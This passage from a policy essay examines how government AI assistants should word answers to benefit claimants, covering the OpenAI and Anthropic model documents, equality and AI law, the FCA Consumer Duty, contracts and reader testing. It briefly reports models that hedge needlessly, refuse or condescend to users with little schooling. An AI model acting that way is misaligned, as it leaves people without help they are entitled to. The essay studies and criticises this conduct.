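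None of the four can see both a reply and its result. Amazon states in its Bedrock documentation that model developers cannot see customers' prompts or replies, so Anthropic would not learn that claimants were misreading a deadline unless someone told it. The Government Digital Service can see the reply but not whether the form arrived. When a form comes late, the DWP can see that it is late but has no view of what the claimant had read.

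A team may not see every instruction its model receives. In one edition of its rules for models, OpenAI (2025) explained that it may insert messages that developers do not know about, and that developers may not receive the model's hidden reasoning.

Dividing the work can also leave nobody to fix a fault. Suppose the DWP notices that replies about refused claims mention the deadline only near the end. The Government Digital Service does not make one-off fixes for particular questions, because each improvement has to work across hundreds of thousands of pages. It could still add a general rule, such as putting any deadline in the first sentence. If the deadline appears late in the reply because the guidance is badly ordered, the DWP could rewrite the page.

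The organisation that decides on a release should answer for the manner of the replies, because it can refuse to release a version that fails. For GOV.UK Chat that is the Government Digital Service, and one named official there should sign off each release. The DWP should answer for the facts and conditions in its guidance, and the two companies for keeping versions available and giving notice of changes. At present some of the responsibility also falls on users, since one of the three messages shown to new users of the app's chat encourages them to double-check answers.

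### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish about manner

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models, told them to answer questions directly instead of listing facts, leave out redundant text, and avoid "excessive hedging", disclaimers and reminders that they are AI. It also favoured longer answers by default on complicated topics, such as the small claims court process. A refused benefit could reasonably have counted as a complicated topic too.

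Each instruction in the Spec has one of five levels of authority, from highest to lowest: root, system, developer, user and guideline. The rules on directness and hedging were guidelines, so a developer or user could override them without saying so outright. OpenAI said it wrote such defaults down because leaving models to work out their style each time "makes model behavior less predictable for people".

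In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI announced on 29 October 2026 that it had reorganised the Spec around five values, including honesty and human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the update removed most of the detailed style guidance and that style is now supposed to adapt to what people prefer.

User preference is a poor guide to how a benefits assistant should answer. People in Sayres and colleagues' study valued long answers and overlooked the questions inside them. The new Spec contains a partial safeguard, a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which states that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" is not using its abilities where people need them most. Mowshowitz also thinks OpenAI was wrong to treat some of the deleted sections, such as "love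 humanity", as merely stylistic.

A public-service team can still keep a deadline prominent by writing its own instruction. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that, under OpenAI's Model Spec, preferences a model infers from context may never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority. If the developer's prompt requires the deadline in the first sentence, a model that follows the Spec will put it there even for a user who seems to prefer long introductions.

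Anthropic relies more on judgement than on rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), the company's account of the values it wants its models to have, rejects help given in a "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt way". It also warns that if Claude learned always to recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics, even when this did not serve the person, it might conclude that it cares more about covering itself than about the person's needs. That attitude could then spread to other subjects. A rule that every benefits answer must end with "speak to an adviser" carries the same risk.

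But Askell and Carlsmith also accept that clear rules make sense where errors are serious enough that predictability and ease of checking become critical. A one-month limit on challenging a refused benefit is such a case. They prefer to explain the rules they give, so a prompt for Claude might read: "Put the deadline in the first sentence, because some people will stop reading there."

#### Whether a public body could enforce these documents

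A government could not rely on either document if replies grew longer or more hedged, because both companies acknowledge that their models do not always behave as described, and both expect to revise the text. OpenAI promised people easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information, but only in its own products, such as ChatGPT. It encourages, but does not require, organisations that build on its models to follow the same principle.

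OpenAI gives developers this freedom partly because it trusts that those who restrict their users too much "will be less competitive in an open market". That reasoning fails for a public service, because a claimant who finds the government's assistant confusing can ask another chatbot but still has to claim through the DWP.

The documents may be more useful as drafting material. Both companies have released them for anyone to copy, so a public body could put the old rule on excessive hedging into a contract, where it would bind the supplier. It could also ask the supplier for evidence of compliance. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests that OpenAI built to measure how well its models follow the Spec, which covered style at the time. Most of the style rules are now gone, so those tests may provide less evidence about manner. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook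 around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has asked the public where they disagree with the new version, so there is still a chance to influence the rules themselves.

### Laws that reach the manner of an answer

#### The United States

The Plain Writing Act of 2010 comes closest to a direct rule. It requires federal agencies to write clearly in documents that people need to get a benefit or service or to file their taxes, and in documents that explain how to comply with federal requirements. Electronic letters, forms and notices count. Congress passed the Act long before agencies had AI assistants, and lawyers could argue over whether a reply that America.gov writes for one person is a "document".

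Winning that argument would not help a claimant much, because the Act bars courts from reviewing whether agencies comply. Agencies have to appoint responsible officials, train staff and publish yearly compliance reports, but someone who lost a benefit because of a badly written reply could not sue under the Act.

#### The United Kingdom

In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have due regard to equality when they make decisions and to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people, which can include providing information in an accessible format. A body that serves the public must consider adjustments in advance, without waiting for a disabled person to complain.

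Courts have enforced both duties. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached the equality duty by using facial-recognition cameras without checking for itself whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept its training data confidential, but this did not excuse the force. A government team would be in a similar position if it relied on Anthropic's tests and never tested its assistant's replies on disabled readers itself. In 2021 the High Court ruled that the government had discriminated against a deaf woman by holding two televised COVID-19 briefings without a sign language interpreter.

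The Act protects people with particular characteristics, such as age, disability and race, but poverty, poor reading and fear are not among them. A claimant with dyslexia may be able to demand an adjustment, but the recently widowed teacher from the earlier example probably could not. The accessibility regulations for public websites and apps also leave out reading level, because they require only the middle level of an international standard for web content, and the standard's criterion on reading level belongs to the top level.

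Anyone can complain about a government department to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman through their MP. The ombudsman expects public bodies to give clear, accurate and timely information, but it can only recommend a remedy. In 2021 it found maladministration in how the Department for Work and Pensions told women born in the 1950s that their state pension age was rising. The department's own research had shown that many of them did not know, but the department took too long to write to them. The ombudsman recommended compensation in 2024. That December the government apologised for the delay but refused to pay, arguing partly that earlier letters would have made little difference.

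#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act bans systems that exploit someone's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if they distort the person's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Unlike the Equality Act, it covers poverty. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. It applies even if nobody intended the harmful effect, but the system must still exploit the vulnerability. An assistant that puts a deadline after long disclaimers serves poor claimants badly without exploiting their poverty, so the ban would rarely apply.

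The Act also classes a system as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them. Providers of such systems must manage risks, including those to vulnerable groups, and design for human oversight. An assistant that collects a claimant's details and tells them they do not qualify comes much closer to this class than one that explains how to challenge a refusal, which falls outside it.

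The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind. A public body that buys such a system now should plan to comply within the life of the contract. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI applies to ordinary assistants too, but it does not make the rest of the reply clearer.

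### The Consumer Duty

British financial firms already work under a rule much like the one a public-service assistant needs. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates them, brought in its Consumer Duty in July 2023. Firms must act to deliver good outcomes for ordinary customers, and one of the four outcomes is that customers understand what firms tell them. A firm's messages must meet customers' information needs, use terms customers are likely to understand, and equip them to make timely, properly informed decisions.

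Where appropriate, a firm has to test messages before it sends them and monitor their effect afterwards. It need not test every letter, but testing matters most when a message prompts a decision or when a misunderstanding could cause harm, much as the FDA concentrates on critical tasks. Firms also have to take account of vulnerable customers. The FCA's guidance lists four sources of vulnerability: poor health, life events, low resilience and low capability. Bereavement is a life event, so the guidance covers the widowed teacher.

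A bank that uses a chatbot to explain what happens after a missed mortgage payment must consider whether distressed customers understand its replies. The government has no equivalent duty when its assistant explains what happens after a benefit claim is refused, although the same language model might write both answers.

The FCA enforces the Duty in several ways:

- A firm's board must review and approve an assessment of customers' outcomes at least once a year.
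- The FCA can ask for the evidence behind that assessment, order an independent review at the firm's expense, restrict the firm's business, fine it or require it to compensate customers.
- Customers can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, whose decisions bind the firm if the customer accepts them.

Customers cannot sue a firm simply for breaching the Duty, so enforcement depends largely on the regulator's supervision. The Duty also sets no pass mark, so each firm decides how many customers must understand a message, whereas the European leaflet test requires 81% for every question.

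The main obstacle to copying the FCA's Consumer Duty is that government assistants have no outside regulator like the FCA. Outside scrutiny matters because a department spends less when claimants miss a deadline, even if nobody there wants them to, just as a bank can profit when customers misunderstand their rights. A minister could adopt the rest of the model without new legislation by requiring tests on readers, separate results for vulnerable groups and a yearly statement that a named official signs. An independent auditor could then check the evidence and publish it.

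### Versions, contracts and incident reports

A team that wants to prevent unplanned changes should start by using a fixed, dated version of its model. It also has to record the system prompt, the search settings and the filters, because changing any of them can reorder a reply. The official guidance, however, has to be updated when the law changes.

The same distinction matters when a team goes back to an earlier version after a fault. Restoring last month's model and prompt is safe only if they work with today's guidance. Otherwise, claimants may receive a well-ordered answer with an old deadline. The earlier model must also still be available, and a host can withdraw it unless the team runs an open model on its own machines. The Government Digital Service tested open models too, but chose the model that gave the most accurate answers at an acceptable speed.

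#### Notice of changes

OpenAI's *Changelog* lists updates to the service that developers use, and a separate page lists models the company plans to withdraw. A team can learn from these pages that a model is going, but not whether its replacement will put a deadline in the first sentence of an answer or the tenth. The team therefore has to run its own questions through the new model before the old one is withdrawn.

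The length of notice decides whether a failed test can lead to a repair. Suppose recruiting and testing readers takes six weeks, revising the prompt takes four, and a second test takes another six. The team needs 16 weeks. With eight weeks' notice, it would have to switch before it knew whether the revision had worked. (These periods are invented.)

#### Contract terms

A public body that hires a company to build its assistant can put these conditions in the contract. A clause might read:

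> The supplier will follow ISO 24495-1 in everything the assistant tells the public. It will give the authority 16 weeks to test each new model before it withdraws the current one. If fewer than 81% of all readers, or of those who read poorly, pass the authority's comprehension test, the authority may keep the current model at no extra cost.

The ISO plain language standard has no pass mark, so a supplier could claim to follow it without showing that anyone had understood a reply. The clause therefore also names a test.

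A team that rents a model from a large cloud company may have to accept the company's usual terms, in which case its best protection is being able to switch suppliers. In Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, Elena Simperl of the Open Data Institute warns governments against long contracts while models keep overtaking one another on price and test scores. A government can put a rival's model through the same test if it owns the test questions, required facts and results, but has to start again if the supplier owns them.

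#### Incidents

Most organisations would record an incident if their assistant gave a wrong deadline. They should also record one if the assistant gave the right deadline but the claimant misunderstood it. The incident report should include the full reply, the model and prompt versions, what the person understood and what they did next. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact, also quoted by Computer Weekly, makes the general point that trustworthiness has to be judged from the position of the person relying on the information.

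These incidents are easy to miss because many people never find out that they misunderstood. The DWP already asks claimants why a request is late, and it could also ask whether they had used an assistant. Advice charities could pass on examples with the claimant's permission. The count would be too low and would depend on how hard people looked, so a rise might only mean better reporting. Even so, if five claimants all mistook the tribunal's deadline for the first deadline, the team would have a specific fault to fix.

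### Objections to a minimum standard

#### Delay

Holding back a new model can keep accurate answers from the public. GOV.UK Chat became more accurate partly because it moved to better models, so a rule freezing the first model would have done real harm.

The effect of delaying a more accurate model to test it depends on how well readers understand its replies. Suppose the new model raises accuracy from 90% to 93%, and 81% of readers understand the current model's replies. About 73% of people now get a correct answer and understand it. With the new model, that share would rise to 75% if its replies were equally clear, but fall to 66% if only 71% of readers understood them. During the delay, about two fewer people in 100 would get a correct answer they understand in the first case, and about seven more would in the second. If the test takes as long as it would otherwise take to notice the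 drop in understanding, waiting is worthwhile when the chance of such a drop is above about one in four.

A weekly check on the text weakens the case for waiting, because the team would notice many faults sooner. The team should correct some faults, such as a wrong deadline, the same day and test the wording afterwards. It can often do this by correcting the guidance the assistant retrieves, without changing the model.

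#### Cost

In the earlier example, comparing two versions took about 560 readers. At £25 each, the test would cost £14,000. A claimant who wrongly loses £75 a week for a year loses £3,900, so the test would be worth its cost if it saved four people from that. (The prices are illustrative.) The team pays for the test from its own budget while the saving goes to claimants, which is a good reason to make the test compulsory.

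Testing 50 subjects separately would cost £700,000 each time the model changed, which few teams could afford. If each reader answered questions about ten replies, much as people in leaflet tests answer a dozen or more questions, the cost would fall to about £70,000, plus the extra cost of longer sessions. Teams could reserve these tests for subjects where a misunderstanding does serious harm and use automatic checks for lower-risk subjects, such as library opening hours.

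#### Readers who need different answers

No single style suits a tax adviser, a blind person listening to a screen reader and someone with a learning disability. A minimum standard can work for all of them if it requires only that everyone receive the step to take, the deadline and any condition that changes what they should do. The language, format and amount of explanation can vary.

It is safer to vary the manner of an answer at a user's request than on a model's guess about that user. In Poole-Dayan and colleagues' experiments, models sometimes refused to answer or were condescending when told that a user had little schooling. A button marked "easier words" lets the reader decide, and the team can test the easier version like any other.

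#### Ticking the box

A team could pass the test each year and learn nothing from it. This risk is greatest when the standard counts activities, such as training courses and signed forms, or when the team always uses the same questions. An outside body could reduce the risk by choosing some of the questions and keeping them secret until the test. Publishing the share of weak readers who found the deadline, rather than a statement that the assistant "meets the standard", would also make a bad result harder to ignore.

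A pass mark can also become a target that nobody tries to beat. At 81%, almost one reader in five still fails. The authority could raise the mark whenever two versions in a row pass comfortably, though it should first check that the questions have not become familiar.

### A short answer first, with detail on request

A short reply with an offer of more detail can serve both hurried and thorough readers. OpenAI's 2025 rules recommended this for voice conversations. For example, if a user asked what to consider when planning a thirtieth birthday party, the model was to mention a few things and offer a detailed list, which the user could safely decline.

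A claimant cannot safely miss a condition, so the short reply has to be complete enough to act on:

> You can ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to look at its decision again. Your CRMR1 form or letter must reach the DWP within one month of the date on your decision letter. You can still ask after that if you have a good reason for the delay. If you already get some PIP, the new decision could lower it.

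This version is 62 words, less than half the length of the direct reply, and gives the step and deadline in the first 35 words. Below it, the assistant could show three buttons: "Get the form", "How to explain your reasons" and "If the DWP says no again". Named buttons are better than "Would you like to know more?" because they show claimants what they can ask about.

Some people will press none of the buttons, just as most people who received a text in Linos and colleagues' trials never opened its link. To test whether the short reply is enough for them, the team can show one group the short reply with buttons and another the full direct reply. It can then ask both groups what they would send, by when, and what they would do if the month had passed. If the first group did worse on the last question, the short reply would need a clearer sentence about late requests.
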